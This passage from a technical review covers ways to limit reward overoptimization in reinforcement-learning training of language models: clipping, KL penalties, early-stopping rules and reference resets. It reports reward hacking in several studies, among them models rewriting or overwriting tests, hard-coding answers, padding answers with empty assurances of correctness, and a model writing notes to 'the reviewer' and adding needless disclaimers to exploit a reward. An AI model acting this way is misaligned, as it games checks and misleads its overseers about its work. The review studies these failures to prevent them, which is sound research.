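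This bias slows the growth of reward exploits that the old policy almost never produced, but does little to slow those that are already common.

### Measuring the whole distribution, and stopping within a batch

Several newer methods fix one or both defects. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence itself. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that this method still discards the gradient of any token beyond the limit. They instead weight each token's gradient according to how far its probability has shifted. The weight shrinks to zero at the limit and turns negative beyond it, which pushes the probability back.

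A simpler safeguard, common in PPO code, is to measure the KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch after each pass over the data, and skip the remaining passes once it exceeds a target. Programmers often call this "early stopping", but it stops training only on that batch, not the whole run. Training then continues with new responses, and the divergence is measured from the policy that generated them.

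### Small updates add up

Suppose clipping worked perfectly and no token's probability could rise by more than 20% in one update. A token that starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises by the full 20% each time would pass 50% on the 47th update, because 1.2 to the power of 47 is about 5,270. Training runs often last hundreds of updates.

The KL divergence between successive policies captures little of this movement. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, each of the 47 updates moves the policy by at most 0.016 nats, and the 47 divergences add up to about 0.07 nats. After those updates, the divergence from the initial policy is about 4.2 nats. Unlike clipping, which subtracts no reward for that shift, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would subtract about 0.42 units.

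The total is so much larger than the sum because KL divergence grows with the square of distance when changes are small. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive this for a broad family of divergences. For KL it gives

KL ≈ ½ × E[(ρ − 1)²].

Doubling every deviation of ρ from 1 therefore quadruples the divergence. If each of T updates moves the policy by k nats in the same direction, the deviations add up, and the total divergence is roughly T² × k. If the directions are random, the updates partly cancel, and the total divergence averages about T × k.

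The rule is exact for a robot controller that draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Shifting the mean by 0.2 standard deviations produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, which is about what Schulman and colleagues measured for PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot. A hundred such shifts in the same direction move the mean by 20 standard deviations and bring the KL divergence from the original controller to 200 nats. If each shift goes up or down at random, the KL divergence after a hundred shifts averages 2 nats.

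Real training falls between these extremes, and for language models the approximation fails once the changes are large. But a persistent flaw in the proxy reward, such as giving longer answers higher scores, pushes the policy in the same direction in every batch, which is a reason to expect the worse case.

Hsu and colleagues give a small example of harmful compounding. In their task, half of 100 actions earned nothing, nearly all the rest earned about 0.5, and one earned 1. When a batch missed the best action, clipped PPO raised the probability of the mediocre ones by up to 20%, which made the next batch less likely to include the best action. About half of the runs got stuck on mediocre actions. A learning rate 100 times lower still left 15% of runs stuck. With a KL penalty toward the previous policy, all 20 runs found the best action. PPO with this penalty approximates mirror descent,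 an exact trust-region method discussed in "When the methods yield the same policy".

A per-update limit caps total drift if the number of updates is fixed. If clipping worked perfectly, twenty updates could make a token at most 38 times as likely. Clipping thus limits the speed of drift, but a separate rule is needed to determine when the policy has drifted far enough.

### Replacing the clip with a quadratic penalty

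Speed may still matter. Çağatan and colleagues report that changing only the per-update rule reduced reward hacking. Their method, Clipping-Free Policy Optimization (CFPO), adapts a formula from *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) to language models. For each token it maximizes

ρA − [ |A| / (2ε) ] × (ρ − 1)².

For a token with a positive advantage, CFPO's objective peaks at ρ = 1 + ε, where PPO starts to clip. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, PPO's objective has a slope of 1 up to ρ = 1.2 and 0 after that. CFPO's slope falls from 1 at ρ = 1 to 0.5 at ρ = 1.1, 0 at ρ = 1.2 and −1 at ρ = 1.4, so it slows the ratio's rise before 1.2 and pushes the ratio back down if it goes past. With a single step per batch, every ratio is 1, so neither CFPO nor clipping limits the update.

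The researchers trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B against a learned reward model. The baseline combined PPO's clipping with RLOO, which calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of other responses to the same prompt from its own. They ran both methods with and without a KL penalty toward the initial model.

| Method | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval | Average of six capability tests |
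|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 3.52 | 5.22 | 59.59 | 0.603 |
| RLOO | 18.17 | 7.25 | 47.00 | 0.531 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 16.39 | 8.15 | 44.12 | 0.505 |
| CFPO | 17.08 | 11.26 | 55.64 | 0.577 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 16.08 | 11.55 | 54.20 | 0.572 |

In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. RLOO and CFPO have similar raw scores, but RLOO keeps much less of its gain than CFPO after the correction. RLOO's responses grew longer as its reward rose during training, while CFPO's stayed about the same length.

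RLOO also lost more of the initial model's abilities. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, RLOO's score fell by more than 12 points and CFPO's by about 4. The average over six general tests fell by 12% for RLOO and 4% for CFPO with the KL penalty, and by 16% and 5% without it. RLOO's losses were concentrated in commonsense and science questions, but with the penalty its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.762 to 0.813.

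Removing the KL penalty made less difference than changing the update rule. Without the penalty, length-controlled scores rose slightly, though both methods retained fewer capabilities. The experiment used only the default coefficient of one training library, on one model, so it does not show that the penalty is dispensable. Çağatan and colleagues also did not compare the methods at equal distance from the initial model; they plotted only the divergence between successive policies. CFPO's reward rose more slowly, so part of its benefit may come from less optimization. An earlier checkpoint of the RLOO run might have shown some of the same benefit.

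On mathematics problems with checkable answers, CFPO's main advantage was stability. GRPO training became unstable at around 8 passes over each batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. CFPO training stayed stable for more passes, but it also broke down at 16 on two of the three base models. Accuracy was otherwise similar, but two of the CFPO models did worse on grade-school mathematics.

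### Penalizing distance from both policies

He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that clipping and a KL penalty interfere with each other when combined. The penalty keeps the new policy near the initial model, π₀, and clipping keeps it near the current policy, π_t. If each defines a region, the next policy has to lie where the regions overlap. Both regions are centered on π₀ at the start of training. As π_t moves away from π₀, the overlap shrinks and excludes high-reward policies that are close to π_t but far from π₀.

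This is a fair description of a single update. Over a whole run, a KL penalty lets the policy keep moving away from the reference model until the added penalty outweighs the added reward. Clipping only increases the number of updates needed to reach that point. The penalty alone determines where the point is, and a smaller β would move it farther from the reference model.

He and colleagues replace the two limits with one objective:

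E[A] − β × { α × KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ π_t) }.

The weight α sets how much of the penalty refers to the initial model. Writing out the logarithms shows that the two penalties combine into one. Their sum is the average, over the new policy's responses, of

ln π − ln(π₀^α × π_t^(1−α)).

That equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from π to a single blended reference proportional to π₀^α × π_t^(1−α). If the initial model pads 10% of its responses, the current policy pads 50%, and α is 0.5, the blended reference pads 25%. As the current policy changes, the blended reference moves part of the way with it.

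In a test on a dataset of helpful dialogue, ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 80.9% of comparisons. PPO with the two penalties in place of clipping won 88.4%, and PPO with both penalties and clipping won 90.4%. Compared directly, these two versions beat ordinary PPO 58.5% and 60.4% of the time. The judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which also provided rewards in the paper's main experiments, so these wins may not reflect true reward. The main experiments are more reassuring because they used a different model as the judge. They tested a related algorithm that imitates the policy's own responses, weighted by reward and by the blended reference. Averaged over three tasks, it won 92.4% of comparisons with the initial model, and GRPO won 85.2%.

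Part of the gain could come from a weaker tie to the initial model. If every update reached its optimum and rewards kept the same scale, the next policy would be proportional to π₀^α × π_t^(1−α) × exp(r/β). Repeating this update settles at the policy that reproduces itself, where π = π_t. Solving for it gives

π ∝ π₀ × exp[ r / (αβ) ],

which is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty toward the initial model with the coefficient αβ instead of β. In the padding example, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the policy ends up padding 90% of the time, exactly as it would under a fixed penalty of 0.05. The term that refers to the current policy changes how fast training gets there and drops out of the final answer.

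He et al. report more reward for a given divergence, but for their main algorithm they measured divergence from the blended reference. This reference moves with the policy, so the numbers are not directly comparable with GRPO's divergence from the initial model.

They also varied α on the helpfulness task with β held at 0.05. Lower values raised performance and made responses longer, as expected from a weaker penalty on distance from the initial model. At α = 0, the method penalized only distance from the current policy, making it a pure trust-region method. The model then produced needlessly long responses, and 8% of them never reached an end-of-text marker.

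## Early stopping: deciding when to end training

Clipping slows drift but does not end it, so a team also needs a rule for ending training. The rule should specify a signal to watch, a threshold at which to act, and which checkpoint to keep. For the medical model trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades, a team could have watched the HealthBench score, stopped after two declines in a row, and kept the checkpoint from step 200.

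The stopping threshold is often the least important choice. If the team has saved its checkpoints and the signal identifies the best one, stopping late wastes computing time but doesn't make the final model worse. A misleading signal does make the model worse, even if the team reacts to it promptly.

### What to watch

Ending training after a fixed number of steps requires no measurement during the run. The number typically comes from an earlier run, and a modest change from that run can move the peak in true reward a long way. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a formula in which proxy reward is 1 − e^(−x), where x is how far training has gone, and true reward is proxy reward minus cx. True reward peaks where the proxy's slope, e^(−x), has fallen to c. Raising c from 0.08 to 0.45 moves the peak from step 22 to step 2.

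A team can set a KL budget and stop training once the policy is a set number of nats from the initial model. This adapts to runs that drift at different speeds, but it measures how far the policy has moved, not how well it performs. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run in which the average validation score fell from 0.795 at step 25 to 0.629 at step 45 while the KL divergence stayed bounded. Scores on the training prompts also fell, so this was a breakdown in training rather than overoptimization, but a KL budget could easily have missed it.

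A held-out reward model, which scores outputs but is not used in training, helps decide when to stop only if its errors differ from the proxy's. *PragReST* (2026) describes a weaker check that selects the checkpoint the training judge scores highest on new prompts. This guards against overfitting but not overoptimization, because the judge is the same.

Even different judges can share a weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The reward was how confidently an evaluator model answered "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Late in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions were filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned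 stock phrases that most of them accepted. This was a harder test than a held-out judge would face, since the policy trained against all four models.

**Human or task evaluation** is usually the closest available measure of true reward, and the most expensive. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. A science model's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4% over the same steps. Stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of about 3 points in medicine and 17 in science.

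Developers can also search the model's responses for exploits and stop training when they find them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back three days to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, changed the training tasks, and resumed training.

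Detecting hacking depends on recognizing the exploit. Anthropic discovered only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to hack. Detecting hacking early may also matter for more than quality, since wider misalignment can appear when hacking begins (see "What each method asks of overseers and what it shows them"). Another option is to look for outliers inside the reward model (see "Experiments that compare the methods directly").

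### Stopping on a signal without training on it

If a team uses an evaluation only to decide when to stop training, its scores never enter the gradient, so no update makes a response more likely because it would score well. The policy can still get better at fooling the evaluation, but only if an exploit of the proxy happens to work on the evaluation too.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a numerical example comparing discarding models that fail a test with training models to pass it. Suppose 90% of the available training methods produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so developers who discard every failure and try another method end up with an aligned model half the time. Now suppose they instead penalize failing the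 test during training, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. Training will probably make that change, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%.

Early stopping resembles discarding failures, except that its checkpoints are successive points in a single run, while MacDermott's models come from independent attempts. If the evaluation has the same bias as the proxy, such as a preference for long answers, its score may rise throughout the run and never trigger a stop.

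Keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint also selects mildly for errors in the evaluation. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen checkpoint will look about 3 points better than it is. This selection effect is much weaker than that of training on the evaluation, where thousands of scored responses would shape the policy at every stage, but it makes the chosen checkpoint's score a poor estimate of its quality.

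The remedy is to measure the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for models that learn by imitation, choosing a checkpoint on one set of examples and evaluating it on another. *Autorubric* picked the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts it used to report the result, and acknowledges that this is not independent confirmation.

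The pressure on an evaluation grows if a team uses it to choose among dozens of runs and then designs the next runs around the winners. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a validation set this way, but he thinks training on it is a much bigger problem in practice. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to a sharp division between training on a proxy and using it for validation. It argues that some proxies are more useful for training and others more useful when held out, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

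### A stopping rule with a proof

All these signals require judgment about when a decline is real. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that provably stops training before true reward falls. The rule doesn't require measuring true reward, but it does require a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

Their setting is a decision process with finitely many states and actions, such as a robot moving on a small grid. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. These frequencies form a vector η with one entry for each state-action pair. A reward function R is a vector of the same length, and a policy's expected reward is the dot product η · R. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in this space, and expected reward rises as η moves in that direction.

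The vectors that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. The disagreement between the proxy and true rewards is the angle between their directions, after removing the parts that no change of policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Training starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is under 90°, true reward rises as well. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and has to turn to run along it. Proxy reward still rises, but by less per unit of distance, and true reward may start to fall. The path then makes further turns, and true reward can start falling at any of them.

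Suppose the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved by η) < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖,

where ‖R_proxy‖ is the length of the proxy's vector, and so the largest gain per unit of distance that is possible.

If the step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, the left side equals ‖R_proxy‖ × cos φ. A true reward within θ of the proxy could make an angle as large as φ + θ with the step, and the step lowers the true reward if that angle exceeds 90°. This is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ.

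If θ = 30°, the threshold is half the maximum gain. Training first moves straight along the proxy, then turns onto a face at 50° to it. The gain per unit of distance drops to 0.64 of the maximum, which is still above the threshold. Training continues, because even the worst possible true reward is at 80° to the path and still rises. The next face is at 70° to the proxy, and the gain drops to 0.34 of the maximum. Training stops there, because a true reward on the far side of the proxy would be at 100° to the path and would fall. A true reward on the near side would be at 40° and would have kept rising, so in that case stopping gives up that increase.

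Karwowski and colleagues also proved that if the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the rule selects the policy with the highest worst-case true reward on that path. Steepest ascent meets this condition.

In tests on 30,400 combinations of small environments and reward functions, true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the early-stopping rule and in none with it. The rule reduced true reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. Randomly generated environments had the smallest average loss. Their median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss. A grid with a cliff along one edge had the largest average loss, and its median loss was almost as large.

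The rule gives up so much true reward because it guards against the worst true reward function within the given angle of the proxy, although in about four in five runs true reward would never have declined. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding overoptimization is essential.

### What the proof needs and language models lack

The rule depends on θ, a bound that nobody has for a language model's reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgments. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the policy overoptimizes as badly as it would without the rule. A very cautious estimate is also of little use, because at θ = 80° the threshold is 98% of the maximum gain and training ends at practically the first turn.

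The distance is also impractical to compute for a language model, because η would need an entry for every combination of text and next token. Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating η from samples, but two long responses are almost never identical, so samples would give little information about how far η had moved.

The shape of the path is also less certain for a language model. In the experiments, training began from a policy that chose all actions equally often, well inside the polytope. A language model already gives nearly all possible tokens a probability close to zero, so it starts near many faces, and its updates change parameters that all responses share. The guarantee would still hold if the path were irregular, but the rule could stop training at a poor point.

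A team could still track how much proxy reward rises with each additional nat of KL divergence, and stop training when the gain becomes too small. This threshold looks much like the β of a KL penalty, and the section "When the methods yield the same policy" examines whether the two are equivalent.

### A step count does not transfer

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much the training time before hacking varies. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems in 325 runs covering 33 settings. In 305 of the runs, a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the function that tested its code. In the other 20, it could do so by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hacked.

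Onset varied with several settings even when the starting model was the same:

- **Number of responses per prompt.** Sampling more responses could bring onset forward, probably because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up and earn reward.
- **Prompt order.** Putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders. Hard problems then come late, when there may be few correct solutions to compete with the hack.
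- **Learning rate.** Most runs used a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it appears that hacking typically did not become dominant before training ended.
- **Random seed.** The researchers ran each of eight settings ten times with the larger model and repeatedly split the ten runs into halves. The median onset in one half missed the median in the other by 23.5% on average. For the order that put the most hackable prompts last, the gap was 44.5%.

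How often the model hacked before training did not reliably predict onset either, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a stronger link between starting frequency and speed in a simpler experiment. Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden bonus for one particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was in 47.7% of stories after 100 steps, still climbing. The findings are compatible, because Prime Intellect changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues also changed the training settings.

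A step count tuned on one recipe therefore may not work for another, and even on the same recipe it needs a wide margin. One option is to stop at the 20th percentile of onset steps over repeated runs, so that four runs in five should end before hacking becomes dominant. That is still too late for most purposes, since nearly half the responses could be hacks by then.

Repeated runs take a lot of compute, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For each prompt, it tracks the probability of a correct response, a hack or anything else. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model to estimate how rewarding one outcome changes the probabilities on every prompt. Its predictions of the median onset of hacking in the larger model were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs. The simulator requires a reliable hack detector and only works for prompts drawn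 from the same pool.

The researchers also used it to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders, and the model wrote slightly more correct code before then. Changing the training recipe can evidently add more useful training time than a precise stopping rule.

### Stopping after two declines

A team can stop training when an evaluation score falls, rather than predicting the right step in advance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, studied a rule that ends a run after two consecutive declines and keeps the best checkpoint. They designed it for companies that train many customers' models on shared hardware, but tested it only on simulated training curves. In 60% of the simulated runs on human feedback, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it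 kept rising.

The table compares the rule with two simpler ones. "Other runs" includes healthy runs on human feedback and some simulated runs of other kinds of training.

| Stopping rule | Stops that were correct | Hacking runs stopped | Other runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluation declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

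The fixed rule stopped every run on human feedback, including the healthy ones. The rule based on training loss did badly because the loss leveled off at about the same time in both kinds of run.

Waiting for more declines made the rule safer but slower. With evaluations at every 15% of training, requiring four declines stopped only 2 of 200 jobs, since few evaluations remained after the peak. Evaluating at every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating at every 30% saved less than 1%.

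These results show that the rule works if real curves look like the simulated ones, and Zhang and colleagues name testing on real training records as the main missing step. The simulated healthy curves were especially easy for the rule to handle because they kept rising. If quality instead leveled off and the scores were independent noise around a constant, any three consecutive scores would be in descending order one time in six, so a long plateau would almost certainly trigger a stop. That would do little harm to the final model if quality had leveled off for good, but if the plateau were temporary, training would end before quality improved again.

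### Noisy and late signals

EvalStop made more wrong stops and missed more hacking runs when the evaluation scores were noisier. It made no mistakes when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.12, 19% of its stops were wrong and it missed 30% of the hacking runs. Zhang and colleagues assumed that errors at successive evaluations were independent, which may not be true of real evaluations that reuse the same prompts.

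A plateau in the training reward is an even less reliable reason to stop. *What Broke & Why* warns that this reward can lag real learning by 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps are almost no evidence that learning has stopped. It recommends using held-out evaluations to decide, and waiting longer than the lag seen in one's own runs. A team can measure that lag by shifting the reward curve against the evaluation curve until the two line up best.

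The harm from stopping late depends on how steeply quality falls after the peak. In a version of the *Critical-State RL* formula with noisy evaluations, stopping on true reward ended training at step 9.2 on average, with a true reward of 0.560. Stopping on the proxy ended it at step 19.0, with a true reward of 0.547, about 2% lower. The science model in *Rubric Dropout* would have lost far more from a long delay. Saved checkpoints limit the damage if the team can still tell which ones came before the decline.

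### Runs with no good stopping point

Early stopping assumes that the model learns the task before it learns to exploit the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes a case where this assumption did not hold. Two small models were trained on medium and hard programming problems and could overwrite the tests. From the first step, the models tried to do this in many responses, but failed because their own code could not pass the tests they wrote. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that only printed a message, and hacking became the dominant behavior. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

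A rule that stops at the first attempt to hack would end this run immediately, before the model had learned anything. A team watching for a trend would see attempts decline after step 10 and might conclude that the problem had gone away. No checkpoint combines good coding with little hacking. Easier problems helped. One of the two models then earned enough reward from honest solutions that it never went back to hacking, though the other still did.

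Prime Intellect found the same difficulty when it asked the model to follow a list of writing constraints and gave the main reward only if a response met all of them. That reward stayed near zero, and the hidden word spread to half the responses in 38 steps. With seven constraints and partial credit for each, the word took 77 steps to spread that far.

The same results suggest that quality may peak at different times for prompts of different difficulty within one run. Suppose it peaks at step 100 on half of the prompts and at step 400 on the other half. Stopping at step 100 gives up most of the later gains on the second half, while stopping at step 400 allows 300 steps of decline on the first. Between those steps, the average score can look flat. Tracking each group separately would reveal the problem, but the same checkpoint would still have to be used for both.

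A better response is to remove or repair the faulty prompts and continue training on the rest. In April 2026, Anthropic began a month-long freeze on changes, during which it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults including reward hacking. It restored them only after fixing them.

Repairing the reward can also make performance peak later in training. Rentschler and Roberts point out that stopping on validation accuracy would have avoided their model's collapse but left the evaluator just as easy to fool. When they showed the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts, accuracy declined only slightly over the same long run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect responses during training and write new penalties for flaws that the reward model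 seemed to encourage. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and produced better models.

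## Reference resets: moving the point from which distance is measured

A fixed KL penalty eventually stalls training, because another nat of divergence would add more to the penalty than to the reward. A reference reset lets training progress again. The team trains with a KL penalty for a while, copies the policy's parameters into the reference model, and continues with the same β. The reset leaves the policy unchanged but returns the penalty to zero.

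In the padding example, where the initial model pads 10% of its responses, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of padding by about 9. Each reset makes the latest policy the reference, so the next stage multiplies the odds by the same factor again.

| End of stage | Padded responses | KL divergence from the initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 nats |
| 2 | 90% | 1.76 nats |
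| 3 | 98.8% | 2.21 nats |

A policy that always pads is only 2.3 nats from the initial model, so three stages cover nearly all of that distance, even though β never changed.

### Many resets amount to a smaller β

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule. Suppose every stage converges to its optimum and the proxy reward r stays the same. The first stage ends at π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r/β), where π₀ is the initial model. The second starts from π₁ and ends at

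π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ exp(2r/β).

After k stages, the policy is

π_k ∝ π₀ exp(k × r/β) = π₀ exp[ r / (β/k) ].

This is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. Ten stages at β = 0.1 therefore end where one run at β = 0.01 would. As k grows, the equivalent penalty shrinks toward zero, and the policy ends up giving only the responses with the highest proxy reward. Resets therefore loosen the limit on drift, and repeated resets leave no fixed limit unless the team sets the number of stages. If it resets at every update, the penalty refers only to the policy that generated the batch, which makes it a soft trust region.

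Resets also matter if the team later repairs the reward. Suppose the repaired proxy scored padded and concise responses equally, so that the optimal policy matched the reference. With the initial model as the reference, padding would go back to 10%. If the team had reset the reference after the second stage, padding would stay at 90%, and the penalty would discourage any move away from it.

### Choosing when to reset

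Some teams reset the reference at fixed intervals, and others do so in response to training metrics. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe how NVIDIA used resets to prolong the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They argue that as a policy moves away from its reference, the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy barely improves. They reset when validation scores fell or stopped rising, or when the divergence spiked. Each "hard reset" also cleared the optimizer's state, its running record of past gradients.

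When the first run's score on programming problems dropped sharply, a hard reset with otherwise unchanged settings restored progress, though it also changed the optimizer's state. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as new training data, a penalty for responses that never ended, or more responses per prompt. The whole recipe raised average scores by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from moving the reference.

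When the validation score falls, EvalStop would end the run instead of resetting the reference. Either response could be right. A reset may help if the updates have become unstable. But if the policy has learned to exploit the reward, copying it into the reference would protect the exploit, so the team should go back to an earlier checkpoint before resetting.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model until its score on a competition exam peaked, then made that checkpoint the reference and resumed training from it with a KL penalty. With β between 0.001 and 0.1, the score still collapsed, but later. With β = 1, it neither collapsed nor improved. Because the reward checked the final answers, the researchers describe the problem as poor generalization rather than a flawed proxy.

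They blame the direction of the KL divergence, which makes the penalty small when the policy drops responses that the reference often gives. A policy that drops half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in the same proportions has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The policy can therefore lose much of its variety with little penalty, wherever the team puts the reference. To fix this, they add a correct answer from the reference model to each group of training responses, and they also reset that reference periodically.

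A team can also reset whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this for image generators in *GARDO*, and they also reset after a maximum number of steps if the threshold has not been passed. A KL budget would end training at the threshold, whereas this rule lets the model move the same distance again after each reset. One of their reasons for resetting is that a fixed reference keeps an image rare if the initial model seldom produced it, even when it scores as well as a common one. By the formula above, resets do not solve that problem, because every stage leaves the relative odds of two images with equal rewards unchanged. Resets help a rare image only if it scores higher than the common one.

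GARDO also applies the penalty to only about 10% of samples, those whose proxy score is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. When trained to render text in images, a model using both resets and this selective penalty reached an accuracy of 0.91 after 600 steps, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary fixed penalty and 0.92 for no penalty. On one held-out measure of image quality, it scored slightly lower than the initial model, while the model trained with the fixed penalty scored slightly higher. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the resets from that of the selective penalty.

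### Letting the reference trail the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. It raises the odds of the preferred response compared with the reference's odds, so it needs a reference policy too. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of updating this reference and called the result Trust Region DPO. The hard version copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. The soft version averages the parameters after every step:

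new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

At α = 0.6, one of the main settings, the reference from three steps ago keeps a weight of only 0.4³, or about 6%, so the current reference follows the policy very closely.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 18.2% with a fixed reference, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. On a smaller model, the researchers used GPT-4 to compare quality at equal KL divergence from the initial model. The methods did about equally well at small divergences. At larger ones, the models with a fixed reference got worse earlier, and lowering β did not let them match the models with a moving reference.

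Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this by how DPO's gradient shrinks during training. Let s be β times the difference between the policy's and the reference's log-odds of the rejected response over the preferred one. Training pushes s down from 0, and the gradient shrinks in proportion to σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.5 at s = 0 and 0.018 at s = −4. DPO also often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to responses that are not in the data. Training can hardly reverse this shift once the gradient and the curvature of the loss have nearly vanished. A reset returns s to 0, which restores the gradient and curvature.

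This explanation does not apply to reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples, which, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, does not make both responses less likely in this way. If resets help there, the reason must be different.

### Moving the policy back instead

Despite its similar name, Elastic Reset tries to undo some of the policy's drift, whereas a reference reset stops counting the drift so far in the KL penalty. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) keep a running average of the policy's parameters during training. At intervals they replace the policy with this average, then restart the average from the initial model. They leave the reference in the KL penalty unchanged.

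The method was tested on a model that translated French into English. A second model then translated the English into German. The reward depended only on the German, so the English could deteriorate. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Training method | German translation | Intermediate English |
|---|---|---|
| English model left unchanged | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
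| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset and a very small KL penalty | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the improvement in German and lost none of the English. A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer technical questions. PPO with a KL penalty cut the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. Adding Elastic Reset kept the share at 11.0%, with a slightly larger gain in reward.

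Noukhovitch and colleagues caution that they measured reward with the same kind of reward model they trained on, because no public benchmark with a gold reward model was available. Their results are therefore good evidence that their method reduces drift, but weaker evidence that it reduces overoptimization.

### Resets against a fixed penalty, with a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with a fixed reference on the Reddit summarization task, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. They trained the proxy on the gold model's preference labels for about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and evaluated each policy by using the gold model to compare its summaries with the human reference summaries. All policies were trained with a variant of GRPO, and the reset runs updated the reference every 200 steps. The researchers tuned β separately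 for each method and took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect.

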